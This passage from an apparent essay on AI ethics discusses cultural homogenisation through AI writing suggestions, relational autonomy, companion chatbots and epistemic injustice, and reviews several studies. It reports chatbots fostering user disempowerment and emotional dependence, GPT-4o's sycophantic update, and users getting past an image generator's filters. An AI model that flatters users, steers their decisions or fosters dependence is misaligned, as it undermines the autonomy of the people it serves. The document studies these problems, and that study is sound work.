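The maternal-health chatbot might be culturally sensitive, greeting women properly and avoiding taboo words, and still talk to them in a way that makes them feel backward. Only the women could say whether it was culturally safe. Or the women might feel entirely respected and like the chatbot so much that they stop visiting the midwives, who then die without passing on their knowledge. A survey of users would be a reasonable test of cultural safety, but it would not detect this loss, which happens to a community over decades.

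### Misrepresentation, homogenisation and taking

Misrepresentation means giving a false or distorted account of a culture. If a model's training data about a festival comes mainly from tourist brochures, the model will describe the festival as a tourist would. Outsiders learn this distorted account, and the community's own children may too if they ask a chatbot instead of a grandparent.

Homogenisation, the narrowing of differences in what people write, think or value, can happen even if every answer an AI system gives is accurate. Millions of people get help from a few models that write in similar ways, and their own writing drifts towards that style.

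A developer can also take cultural material without consent. The community then loses control over who uses its songs, designs or remedies, even if the content of its culture stays the same.

The usual response to misrepresentation is to collect more and better data, but this can make the taking of knowledge worse. To describe the midwives' remedies accurately, the ministry's contractor needs detailed recordings. A model that learns more from these recordings is more useful to a company that wants to sell the remedies, and it gives people less reason to ask the midwives. Some knowledge also belongs only to certain people, such as women who have given birth, and a chatbot that explains it to everyone breaks that restriction even if the explanation is correct. The contractor can delete a recording but can't easily remove what a model has learned from it. Zhang and Lu warn in *Beyond Preference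 Aggregation* that even well-meant efforts to include diverse values may turn living social relations into "extractable data representations".

Asking for consent would help, but it wouldn't remove the conflict. The midwives might withhold some remedies, and a benchmark of cultural knowledge would count the absence of those remedies from the model as a failure.

### Writing suggestions for Indian and American users

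The most direct experimental evidence concerns homogenisation. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States through a crowdworking site. Each participant had lived in only one country. They each wrote four pieces in English of at least 50 words, about a favourite food, a favourite public figure, a favourite festival or holiday, and a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. The topics follow the psychologist Geert Hofstede's picture of culture as an onion, in which visible symbols, heroes and rituals surround a core of values. The researchers used the leave email to get at those values.

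Researchers randomly assigned 36 Indians and 29 Americans to get suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed, and 24 Indians and 29 Americans to write unaided. Each suggestion was at most ten words long, and writers could accept it with one key or keep typing. The researchers didn't tell the model to favour American culture, but the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

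Both groups wrote faster with suggestions, but the Indians relied on them more. On average, the model supplied 53% of the text in the Indians' pieces and 42% in the Americans'. The Indians also altered suggestions in slightly more of their tasks, and each suggestion they accepted sped up their writing less.

Agarwal and colleagues measured homogenisation by turning each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that a program assigns so that similar texts get similar lists. The average similarity between Indian and American pieces on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, out of a maximum of 1. The effect size, which compares the change with the ordinary spread of scores, was 0.44. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Pieces also became more alike within each country, with effect sizes of 0.26 for Indians and 0.33 for Americans.

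These figures don't show which group moved, so Agarwal and colleagues compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who didn't, and then the reverse. Suggestions moved the Indians toward the Americans' natural style (effect size 0.22) more than they moved the Americans toward the Indians' (0.12). Some of that gap may reflect the Indians' heavier use of the tool. The researchers count that heavier use as part of the finding, because people who rely more on a tool are more exposed to its influence.

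They also trained a simple program to predict each writer's country from the embeddings. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% on unaided pieces to 83.5% on assisted ones. On the leave emails alone, which mention no festivals or dishes, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "India" would have been right for 55% of the assisted emails, so the program detected very little difference between the two groups of writers.

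One person writing without AI suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family at Diwali. A writer with suggestions still mentioned lamps and fireworks, but left out the worship and wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". An unaided account of biryani described a Malabar recipe with nutmeg, served with lemon pickle and date chutney, while an assisted one praised its "rich flavors and spices". The researchers chose these pairs as illustrations, so the examples can't show how common the pattern was.

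There is little evidence that AI suggestions changed what people chose to write about. No Indian writing unaided chose sushi as a favourite food, while it appeared in three assisted pieces. Among the Indian writers, 3 of 24 wrote about Christmas unaided and 5 of 36 did with suggestions. For Indian public figures, the numbers were 13 of 24 and 16 of 36. Groups this small could easily differ this much by chance, and Agarwal and colleagues draw only a tentative conclusion from the differences.

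The statistical test also exaggerates the certainty of the main similarity result, though not the size of the effect. It treated 2,784 pairs of Indian and American pieces as separate observations, but the pairs came from 53 unaided writers, and each piece appeared in dozens of pairs.

### Replications and longer studies

The closest follow-up, *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), tested hypotheses registered in advance on emails that 86 Japanese and 89 American employees wrote to an imaginary boss in their own languages. Each person wrote one email alone and two using ready-made AI drafts, one direct and the other full of apologies and polite hedges. The researchers counted markers of the indirect style per 100 words.

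Without AI, the Japanese emails contained more of these markers than the American ones. The direct draft lowered the Japanese writers' scores by 3.70 markers, while the indirect draft changed them by only 0.23. The indirect draft changed the Americans' scores by 4.90, and the direct draft changed them by 0.53. So this kind of influence doesn't require a Western model and a non-Western user, since an assistant that followed Japanese email conventions would change American emails just as readily.

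It isn't very surprising that the unfamiliar style had more effect, because on average more than 85% of the words in the finished emails came from the draft, whichever draft it was. People whose own style was far from the draft's had further to move. The researchers had also picked the drafts for maximum contrast. The models they tried wrote more indirectly in response to Japanese prompts than to English ones, which suggests the models already adapt to some extent. The experiment measured the effect of a mismatched draft without testing how often a Japanese office worker would get one. Its results also cover only willing users, since the analysis left out the 36% of Americans who didn't ask for both drafts.

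According to Sakai and colleagues, *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) again found that Indians accepted AI suggestions at a higher rate than Americans. This supports the finding about reliance, but does not by itself support the finding that their writing converged.

Studies that follow writing over years are harder to interpret. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) rechecked Liu's earlier finding that conservatives' comments on a Reddit forum had grown more alike after ChatGPT appeared, while liberals' comments on another forum had changed much less. They replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed what the users had been saying. The difference between the two groups was still 81% of its original size, so the measure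 had mostly been tracking comment length. Text length also accounted for an apparent convergence on two technical question-and-answer sites.

This problem probably doesn't affect the Indian and American experiment, because all the groups wrote pieces of similar length. Liu and Shu rated none of the one-off comparisons that used comparable embeddings as at risk. But they looked at 12 studies that compared texts over time and couldn't confirm that any had corrected the similarity scores for length. Researchers can avoid embeddings by counting particular words. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) examines vocabulary in news writing over time, but journalists' choice of words is a small part of any culture.

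### What a short writing task cannot show

A man who accepts an AI's bland sentence about Diwali may still worship Laxmi that evening. Cultural integrity depends on whether he teaches his children to do the same, and no one can learn that from 50 words of English written for strangers. Neither experiment tested whether people wrote differently once the tool was gone. Sakai and colleagues say that testing this would require following people before, during and after a period of using AI.

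Small changes in text could plausibly build up over time. Sakai and colleagues suggest that people who receive more direct emails may come to expect directness and write that way themselves. Agarwal and colleagues describe a loop in which AI-assisted writing goes online and becomes training data for the next model. Neither experiment tested these links. The Japanese and American emails in the 2026 study still differed clearly when people wrote alone, even after decades of global business and several years of chatbots. However, the study can't show whether the gap used to be wider.

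The experiments also can't show that anyone imposed anything. In the Indian and American study, participants ignored or rejected about 88% of the suggestions they saw, and nobody forced them to keep the rest. But they may not have noticed the overall effect, and a worker whose email program turns suggestions on by default has less choice than a volunteer who knows they are in an experiment. To detect damage to a culture, researchers would have to compare communities that adopted such tools at different times and see whether young people in each still learned the practices that older people valued.

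### Who owns the meaning of a word?

Some people object to a company's power to decide what their words mean, and better suggestions would not satisfy them. In *Digital Sovereignty Means Breaking the Western Monopoly on AI Meaning*, Mukherjee and Mathew (2026) argue that a few Western developers decide what counts as harm, humour or a threat in languages such as Kannada and Amharic. They want "semantic sovereignty", a community's right and ability to make sure that digital systems represent its language, culture, values and knowledge fairly. In practice, this means "semantic ownership", in which the community defines and manages an AI system's purpose. They borrow the model from Canadian First Nations' principles for controlling data about themselves.

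They compare several ways to do this. A community could control the data for a model's initial training, which would change the model most deeply, but they say nobody has yet made the huge investment this would need. The community could instead supply rules for the model to look up when answering, which is cheaper but leaves its defaults unchanged. They favour a version of Constitutional AI, a training method from the company Anthropic. Native speakers and cultural experts would write a set of principles, the model would use them to criticise and revise its own answers, and a second model would score the answers to guide further training.

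Mukherjee and Mathew point out that written principles make failures easier to diagnose. If a model misjudges a word that carries a caste insult, testers can check whether it failed to recognise the word or recognised it but followed its default behaviour instead of the community's rule. This is an advantage over a test that shows only that the answer was wrong.

Their example also shows the main difficulty, which is that Kannada speakers don't all agree about caste. A panel of privileged speakers might call a word ordinary, and the people it is used against might call it a slur. Saying that the community owns the meaning doesn't settle which of them should write the principle. The argument is more persuasive as a demand for authority over the rules of a particular system, such as a content filter for Kannada, than as a claim to own a language. Lexicographers don't need permission to record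 how people use a word, and an accurate dictionary would include both views.

### Cultures that change, disagree and oppress

One of the unaided Indian writers mentioned that biryani is supposed to have come to India with the Mughals. If so, a policy of keeping out foreign influence would have excluded it. Younas (2025) argues in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* that cultures develop partly through contact with one another. He accepts that treating their ethical traditions as impossible to compare protects cultural integrity, but warns that it can lead to a stalemate in which nobody can cooperate without giving up core values.

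Cultural integrity allows for change, which partly answers this objection, but whether a change does damage then depends on what counts as outside imposition. If the ministry closes the midwives' clinics, that is clearly imposition. It is much harder to call it imposition if women use the chatbot because they find it more convenient, though the complaint would be stronger if they had no comparable service that mentioned midwives.

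The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin raised a more serious objection in her 1997 essay "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?" She argued that many customs that groups seek to protect give men control over women, particularly in marriage, sex and childbearing, and that older men usually speak for the group. In her view, women in a strongly patriarchal minority might be better off if its culture changed, or even died out as its members joined a less sexist society, than if the law helped preserve it. She wanted women, especially younger women, to take part in any negotiation over group rights.

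In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher who defends minority rights, offered a way to separate acceptable group claims from unacceptable ones. *External protections* shield a group from the decisions of the larger society. A rule that the contractor may not copy the midwives' songs without consent is an example. Kymlicka thinks liberals can support such protections when they make groups more equal. He thinks they should reject *internal restrictions*, which limit the freedom of a group's members to question or abandon its customs. These would include a rule that the chatbot must not discuss contraception with unmarried women because the elders disapprove.

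Okin thought this test allowed too much, because much of the pressure on women is informal and happens at home. If the elders helped write the chatbot's principles and asked only that it speak "as a good family would", the chatbot might never refuse a question, yet keep reminding a young woman what her husband's mother will think. The request would then work like an internal restriction, though it looks like an external protection against the manners of the capital. Reading the principles wouldn't reveal the problem, so developers would have to ask young women in private how the chatbot affects them. International law partly supports this concern. Convention 169 protects customs only where they are compatible with human rights, and the Declaration guarantees its rights equally to men and women.

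Zhang and Lu go further and criticise proposals that treat "Indigenous communities" or "Global South users" as stable units with preferences for developers to collect and add up. They point out that a well-paid technology worker and an insecurely employed content moderator in the same country may have very different relations to AI. Their alternative, *Relational Pluriversal Alignment*, would give more say to people who bear more of the risk from AI systems, whatever their culture. It would look at people's working conditions and dependence on platforms instead of fixed identities, and draw on solidarity between people in different places who face similar risks.

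For the invented district, this would mean starting with the women who will use the chatbot, the midwives who may lose work and the raters in the capital, instead of asking someone to speak for the local culture. That makes it harder for the elders to pass off their own interests as everyone's. But this approach is hard to reconcile with semantic ownership and Article 31, which both need a reasonably definite community to hold the rights. A company that wanted the midwives' remedies could argue that "the community" can't refuse because it has no fixed membership.

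Zhang and Lu call their proposal more a critical lens than a design blueprint, and they haven't tested it on a system. They also don't explain how to decide between people who are all badly affected. For example, the pregnant women might want the chatbot to answer every question at any hour, while the midwives might want it to send routine questions to them.

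## What does relational autonomy add to worries about dependence and manipulation?

On the ordinary view, people choose autonomously when they understand the choice, make it intentionally and are not controlled by anyone else. Medical students learn a version of this view from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, the textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. It suggests judging a chatbot by whether its information was accurate and whether it deceived or pressured the user. Laws against manipulative AI are based on much the same idea.

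Relational accounts keep that test and add questions about the user's position: whom else she can talk to, who controls the terms on which she gets help, and whether she still thinks her own judgement counts. Her position can worsen in any of these ways without anyone lying to her or tricking her. But so far researchers have found few clear cases of this, and they mostly can't show that a chatbot was responsible.

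### Relationships as causes and as ingredients

Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar gathered many of the arguments in their 2000 collection *Relational Autonomy*. They used the name for a family of views that share the premise that people form their identities within social relationships and under the influence of class, race and gender. They thought feminists needed the idea of autonomy to explain what oppression takes from women. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) deny that a relational view conflicts with individuality, because they think relationships make individuality possible.

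On a *causal* account, relationships help people acquire and keep the abilities that autonomy requires. A girl learns to weigh reasons by arguing with her parents, and as an adult she stays in practice by talking things over with friends. Hardly anyone disputes this. On a *constitutive* account, having certain relationships with others is part of being autonomous. Marina Oshana defended a strong version of this account in a 1998 paper. She argued that a contented slave isn't autonomous, even if he freely accepted slavery, because someone else has authority over how he lives.

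Suppose the ministry lets husbands in the invented district switch off their wives' access to the maternal-health chatbot, and no husband ever does. On a causal account, the women lose autonomy only if knowing about the switch makes them more timid. On a constitutive account like Oshana's, they are already less autonomous, because they can get this help only as long as their husbands allow it. A researcher who tested the women's knowledge or reasoning might find no change.

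### Mackenzie's three dimensions

In the 2014 essay "Three Dimensions of Autonomy", Mackenzie argued that autonomy has three dimensions, which philosophers had been treating as one. *Self-determination* means having the freedom and opportunities to make important choices and act on them. *Self-governance* means having the skills to reach decisions that express one's own values. *Self-authorisation* means regarding oneself as entitled to run one's own life, which takes self-respect and self-trust and depends on whether other people treat one as able to answer for one's decisions. Each comes in degrees, and a person can have one without the others. A political prisoner, for example, may know exactly what she values but have almost no opportunity to act on it.

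The invented chatbot could reduce self-determination even if every message were accurate. If it works so well that the ministry stops paying the midwives, a woman who wants a midwife may no longer be able to find one. It could also add opportunities, as one that arranged transport would have done for the young woman in Mali whose husband was away.

Self-governance depends on how a woman reaches her decision. She may be torn between giving birth at the clinic, which is safer if she bleeds, and at home, where her mother can stay with her. A chatbot would help her decide if it asked what worried her most about each. If it gave her a finished birth plan and a script for talking to her mother-in-law, it might save her an argument, but the plan could easily reflect the hospital manual's priorities more than hers.

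Self-authorisation is at stake if the chatbot ends every answer by telling her to get her husband's agreement. She may come to think that the decision isn't hers, even though the medical advice is sound and nobody has deceived her. If her family already treats the decision as someone else's, a chatbot that addressed her as the person who decides might strengthen her confidence. But the same wording might discourage her from consulting a sister who helps her think. A developer can use Mackenzie's distinctions to identify what to weigh here, but not to decide how much each consideration should count.

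### Can a willing choice fail to be autonomous?

Many philosophers hold that autonomy depends on how someone came to want something, not on what she wants. Stoljar argued against these *procedural* accounts in her own chapter of the 2000 collection. She discussed women who had taken risks with contraception, partly because they had absorbed the idea that a respectable woman doesn't plan to have sex. These women had weighed costs and benefits and could pass the usual procedural tests. Stoljar still thought their choices weren't autonomous, because a false and oppressive norm had shaped them. Accounts like hers are called *substantive* because they limit what an autonomous person can want or the social position she can occupy.

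John Christman set out the main objection in a 2004 paper. A substantive account may imply that a devout woman isn't autonomous even if she has thought hard about a life of obedience to her husband and prefers it. But liberals respect people's decisions and count their views because they regard those people as autonomous, so denying her that status gives officials an excuse to overrule her for her own good. Christman accepts that relationships shape people, but he objects to building equality into the definition of autonomy because that turns it into an ideal of how to live. On his own account, whether she is autonomous depends roughly on whether she would feel alienated from her commitment if she reflected on how she came to have it.

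Chatbot developers face a version of this problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, studied conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They found that exchanges with a moderate or severe potential to disempower users were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up from them. Some of those users may like being told what to do. If so, training Claude to stop telling them what to do would override their preference.

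Mackenzie replies to the objection by separating judgements about a woman's autonomy from decisions about how to treat her. If social conditions have damaged her autonomy, justice requires improving them so that she has more options and recognition. Coercion would usually make things worse, because it treats her as someone whose decisions don't count. She can also fall short on one dimension of autonomy and still have a claim to be heard.

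Andrea Westlund proposes a different condition for autonomy. On her account, a woman who defers to her husband is autonomous as long as she is prepared to answer for her deference when others challenge it. She might cite scripture or the peace of the household, and she doesn't have to convince her critics. She would fail the condition only if she could do no more than repeat what her husband thinks. The condition is relational because it concerns how a person responds to other people, but it doesn't prescribe a way of life.

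These replies answer the objection about coercion well, but the objection about nagging less well. A chatbot that keeps suggesting that a contented user ring her friends doesn't coerce her, but it does impose the developer's view of how she should live. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, a study of conversations with companion chatbots, that the label "overreliance" can carry assumptions about how people ought to seek support, and that a false alarm may disrupt a relationship that a user finds helpful. They favour mild measures matched to the behaviour, such as asking a user who keeps deferring to the chatbot to give her own view before it gives one. They would require more evidence for more intrusive measures.

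Paternalism is less of a worry when a rule restricts the company or the ministry rather than the user. Forbidding the ministry to give husbands a switch does not overrule any woman's choice about her own life. But a rule that took a companion app off the market would also take it away from people who want it.

### A companion that its maker can change

In February 2023 the company Luka removed sexually explicit roleplay from Replika, its companion app. Users who had talked to their companions for months or years found them cold and distant, like different people. Someone checking the update for manipulation might well find no lie or trick.

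Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that a provider's power over an AI companion is itself a moral problem. This is the power to rewrite how the companion behaves, unilaterally and from outside the conversation, so that nobody inside the conversation can answer for the change. Lange thinks companion apps fail three conditions that the norms of friendship and love assume: each party's contributions are its own, no outsider can decide how either party behaves, and no outsider can replace one of them while the relationship continues.

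Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, call human-AI relationships "layered" because the provider is a third party to them. Outsiders shape many human relationships too, and Lange takes up their comparison with parents who employ a nanny. The parents can set the nanny's duties and dismiss her, but they can't change her temperament overnight while she goes on looking after the child, as a provider can with an AI.

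Lange also doesn't think that honesty would solve the problem. In Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Cyrano hides beneath Roxane's balcony and gives Christian the words that win her. Telling Roxane would end the deception, but Christian still couldn't answer for words that weren't his. A woman in one of Nguyen and colleagues' transcripts told her companion that she would hold it responsible if she and her boyfriend broke up and everything went badly, but on Lange's account, nobody in that conversation could take that responsibility.

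Lange thinks this power becomes wrong when a company also designs the companion so that users expect commitment and care from it, though other considerations can outweigh the wrong. The maker of a calculator app can change it at will because users don't confide in it. Lange applies a weaker version of the argument to general-purpose chatbots if their providers can foresee that people will treat them as companions. He proposes independent review of updates that affect established relationships, advance notice with a period for opting out, and a rule that companies shouldn't let a companion promise always to be there unless they will honor the promise.

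A company that can change its model without notice can use that power to fix a bad update as well as to release one. In April 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model markedly more flattering, conceded that it had become too sycophantic, and reversed the change within days. A compulsory notice period before updates might have left people talking to the flattering version for longer. Any such rule would need an exception for urgent fixes, and companies would be tempted to call most of their changes urgent.

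Lange's argument concerns expectations, and relational autonomy gives a separate reason to worry about the same power. If a woman works out what she thinks by talking to a companion, whoever can change the companion can affect how well she governs herself. On a causal account, this matters when an update makes her thinking worse. On a constitutive account, her dependence on the company might reduce her autonomy even if the company never changed the companion. The constitutive account is harder to accept, because people also depend on bus companies and landlords who can change their terms. Someone who defends it has to explain which kinds of dependence reduce autonomy. Intimacy is a plausible answer, but hard to turn into a rule.

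### Other people and one's own judgement

An AI companion can weaken a user's other relationships even if it never criticises anyone. Someone who can get sympathy at any hour may call her sister less, and the sister may eventually stop expecting her calls. Schiller and colleagues worry about AI assistants that predict what users want and act before the users do, and they note that such an assistant, unlike a human one, has no position of its own in the world. A sister, by contrast, may have met the user's boyfriend and formed her own view of him.

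People can also lose trust in their own judgement without anyone manipulating them. In a 1994 paper, Paul Benson adapted the film *Gaslight*, in which a husband tricks his wife into believing she is going mad. In Benson's version, the husband is a doctor who sincerely follows the medical science of his time and concludes that his passionate, imaginative wife is ill. She believes him and no longer thinks herself fit to act on her own decisions. She can still reason, but she has lost something close to what Mackenzie calls self-authorisation, and arguably some of her standing as a knower. A chatbot might have a similar effect by being right so often that a user no longer thinks it worthwhile to form her own views.

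### What conversation logs show

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They define an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it moves someone towards false beliefs, value judgements that aren't authentically hers, or actions that don't fit her values. One AI model filtered out plainly irrelevant conversations, such as technical work, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. To protect privacy, the researchers studied automatic summaries of similar conversations.

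Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100 of the 1.5 million. But the rates depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software. In some of the romantic cases, Claude scripted messages over 50 or more exchanges, including the emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before sending them.

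The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways that didn't reflect their values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted, then regretted it and said it wasn't like them. Sharma and colleagues found no clear case of distorted value judgements. They consider these figures lower bounds, since people who regret a message may never tell Claude, and people who have absorbed a chatbot's values may not notice.

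Most of these users had asked for the verdicts and instructions Claude gave them, and they seldom pushed back. An investigator who looked only for pressure from Claude would therefore have missed many of the cases.

Researchers can learn little from logs about the rest of a user's life. A man who asks Claude whether to leave his wife may have already asked three friends, or may have none to ask. The ratings also came from Anthropic's models judging the company's own product. Sharma and colleagues checked them against human ratings, and over 95% were within one level, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. They also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations users submitted with feedback, but the kind of person who submits feedback may have changed.

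Their definition captures self-governance much better than it captures Mackenzie's other dimensions. They hold that a prisoner can be empowered if she understands her situation and acts on her own values within it, so they set aside how many options she has. They treat a user who habitually ranks the AI's judgement above her own as more likely to be disempowered. Mackenzie and Benson could count that habit as a loss in itself, at least in severe cases. Some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for routine decisions, although some of this was roleplay.

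### What a trial and donated chats show

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by a team from MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, so the trial can show the effects of those differences. It can't show what longer use causes, because participants chose how much longer to talk, or what chatbot use itself causes, because there was no comparison group without a chatbot.

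Participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also spent less time with other people. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group, so they couldn't rule out other explanations, such as holidays or the season. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores. Heavy use might have caused this, or people who were getting lonelier might have turned to ChatGPT more.

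Most participants weren't heavy users. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and after a week their average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The trial therefore provides little information about someone who talks to a companion for hours. None of the four main outcomes measured whether people trusted their own judgement or made decisions they later stood by.

Nguyen and colleagues studied far fewer people but could read their conversations. They analysed 114 chats donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after excluding chats that were only roleplay. Three to five coders checked each chat for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. They found at least one of the behaviours in 63.2% of the chats and an observable harm in 10.5% (12 chats).

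The figure of 63.2% is less alarming than it sounds. The most common behaviour, found in 58 chats, was treating the AI as a real companion. One user, for example, asked a chatbot about its life as a spy. Behaviours closer to a loss of relational autonomy were much rarer. Users gave the AI authority over emotional judgements in 13 chats and said they didn't need to talk to other people in five. Among the harms, the coders found a loss of autonomy in two chats and damage to self-trust in two.

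Some of the harms are also debatable. The coders recorded negative emotions most often, and one case was a woman who, after talking to her chatbot, felt bad about having made fun of her boyfriend's interests, which might mean she had learned something about herself. The list of harms includes dependency and the list of behaviours includes emotional dependence, so it is not surprising that the two often appeared together. The chats also contain only what users chose to tell a companion, and a user whose friends had drifted away might never have mentioned it.

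### Evidence that users gain autonomy

Most of the evidence for gains comes from users' own accounts. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions and found people using chatbots to process emotions, rehearse difficult conversations and reflect on their beliefs. They could talk at any hour, without fear of judgement and without burdening anyone. For someone whose family punishes dissent, a chatbot may be the only place to try out a thought before saying it aloud.

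This is weak evidence of greater autonomy, because Reddit users aren't typical and people who feel they are thinking more clearly may be wrong. Huang and colleagues also report emotional dependence and unreliable mental-health advice. They treat autonomy as a psychological need and connect it with moral and existential reflection, so their findings are more relevant to self-governance than to a person's options or social standing.

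Chatbots can also encourage people to turn to each other. In Fang and colleagues' trial, an automatic classifier labelled about 23% of ChatGPT's messages in text conversations as reminding users of the value of human connection. The researchers didn't test whether the reminders worked.

One woman in Nguyen and colleagues' study talked to a companion called Lexa about her stepfather, who kept violating family boundaries, and her mother, who didn't support her. Lexa mostly affirmed the woman's view, but also helped her consider other people's and encouraged her to seek human support. The woman reported that talking to others had helped her improve as a person. She also told Lexa that she would always love it, and the coders counted her chat among the 12 with harms. When Lexa suggested a therapist, she said she couldn't afford one. In Mackenzie's terms, she lacked an opportunity, and better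 advice from Lexa would not have given her one.

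## What is epistemic injustice when a machine takes part in the exchange?

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" in a 2007 book. The listeners in her examples have minds, and some are prejudiced. When a chatbot ignores what a midwife types, it isn't obvious that anyone has listened to her, let alone disbelieved her out of prejudice. Philosophers have still extended Fricker's ideas to AI. The extension is convincing where developers build their own prejudices into a system, or where people depend on systems that lack their concepts. In other cases, "epistemic injustice" is often just a new name for a system's error rate.

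### Disbelief, missing concepts and silence

Fricker called the loss of credibility through prejudice testimonial injustice. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) illustrates it with the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. After the city switched its supply to the polluted Flint River, residents reported discoloured tap water that smelled of sewage. Officials kept dismissing their complaints, and the crisis got national attention only after academic researchers found alarming levels of lead.

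Flint fits Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice if the officials would have believed the same complaint from richer or whiter residents. If they would have dismissed anyone to protect their reputations, they did something seriously wrong, but it wasn't testimonial injustice in her sense.

Fricker's best-known example of hermeneutical injustice is sexual harassment. Before the term existed, a woman whose boss kept touching her might have struggled to explain, even to herself, why she dreaded going to work. If she told people what he did, they might have said he was only flirting. Her boss lacked the concept too, but he didn't suffer for it. Fricker blames the gap on *hermeneutical marginalisation*, where some groups have too little part in shaping the concepts everyone uses. She thinks this kind of injustice can happen without a culprit.

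Black feminist scholars such as Patricia Hill Collins had already written about whose knowledge counts, and Kay and colleagues note the criticism that Fricker gave such work too little credit.

In a 2011 paper, Kristie Dotson described two ways people silence speakers. In *testimonial quieting*, an audience doesn't recognise a speaker as someone who knows things, so nothing she says has any effect. In *testimonial smothering*, the speaker holds back because she expects the audience to mishandle what she says. In the invented district, a guardrail that discards every message from a midwife would quiet the midwives. If they noticed and stopped writing, they would be smothering their own testimony. The chatbot's logs would then contain fewer discarded messages, which an auditor could mistake for an improvement.

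### Four categories for generative AI

Kay and colleagues divide epistemic injustice in generative AI into four categories. *Amplified testimonial injustice* happens when a model picks up prejudiced claims from its training data and repeats them to a large audience. Their evidence comes from NewsGuard, an organisation that tracks misinformation. In January 2023, it gave 100 prompts based on known falsehoods to GPT-3.5, which produced the false claim in 80 of its responses. That March, GPT-4 did so in all 100. One falsehood was that the victims of the 2018 Parkland school shooting and their relatives were actors hired to promote gun control, a claim that discredits people who saw the attack or lost children in it. NewsGuard deliberately asked for falsehoods, so the tests don't show how often ordinary users saw such claims, and both models are now old.

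In *manipulative testimonial injustice*, people deliberately use a model to discredit others. For example, users of the forum 4chan shared instructions for getting past the filters of Microsoft's Bing Image Creator to make white supremacist memes. Deepfakes also make it easier to dismiss real evidence. A congressional candidate in Missouri claimed that the video of police killing George Floyd was a deepfake.

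In both of these categories, the model is the speaker and people are the hearers. Kay and colleagues say the injustice then requires people to give the algorithm too much credibility, so that they believe its output over the person it discredits. This extends Fricker's account only modestly, because newspapers and textbooks can spread prejudice in much the same way.

*Generative hermeneutical ignorance* means that a system lacks the cultural understanding to represent a group's experience. A blogger's set of pictures from the image generator Midjourney showed groups from various historical periods, including Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors, all smiling at the camera like modern Americans. In one, Spanish conquistadors smiled beside Aztec warriors. Kay and colleagues explain that raters and safety checks can miss such mistakes because the mistakes reflect misunderstandings common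 in the surrounding culture.

*Hermeneutical access injustice* means that people get worse access to knowledge because of who they are, for example the language they speak. Researchers asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes. For one aimed at alleged members of the Kurdish militant group PKK, it gave lower numbers on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. For Israeli airstrikes, it gave higher numbers in Arabic than in Hebrew.

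The airstrike example involves two possible wrongs. A reader who gets a false number is misinformed, whichever side she is on. If the number is too low because the training text left out witnesses' accounts, the witnesses' word has also been discounted. The difference in numbers between languages doesn't show which number is wrong or why.

### Can a chatbot erase a concept?

*A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) adds a category called *generative hermeneutical erasure*. In this kind of injustice, a community gradually loses ways it used to trust for making sense of experience, because AI systems suppress differences between its concepts and the majority's. Unlike hermeneutical ignorance, which misrepresents a community, erasure would leave its members less able to understand their own lives.

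In Mollema's explanation, models are trained mostly on Western sources, so their answers tend to use Western concepts. The answers don't identify these concepts as Western, so users may take them as neutral fact. As people rely on chatbots for more of their learning, they use local concepts less and may eventually lose them. Mollema compares local concepts to what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called hinges, which are ideas people hold fixed so that they can ask questions about other things. Without the hinge, those questions no longer make sense.

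The main example is the traditional thought of the Akan people of West Africa, in which *okra* gives life to the body, *sunsum* is a principle that activates a person, *mogya* is blood understood as a person's social nature, and *ntoro* is a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025 Mollema asked ChatGPT four questions, including what gives life to the body and how fatherhood shapes children. None of the answers mentioned the Akan concepts. Mollema objects that ChatGPT never uses these concepts by default, but accepts that it can define them when asked and doesn't want it to give everyone Akan answers.

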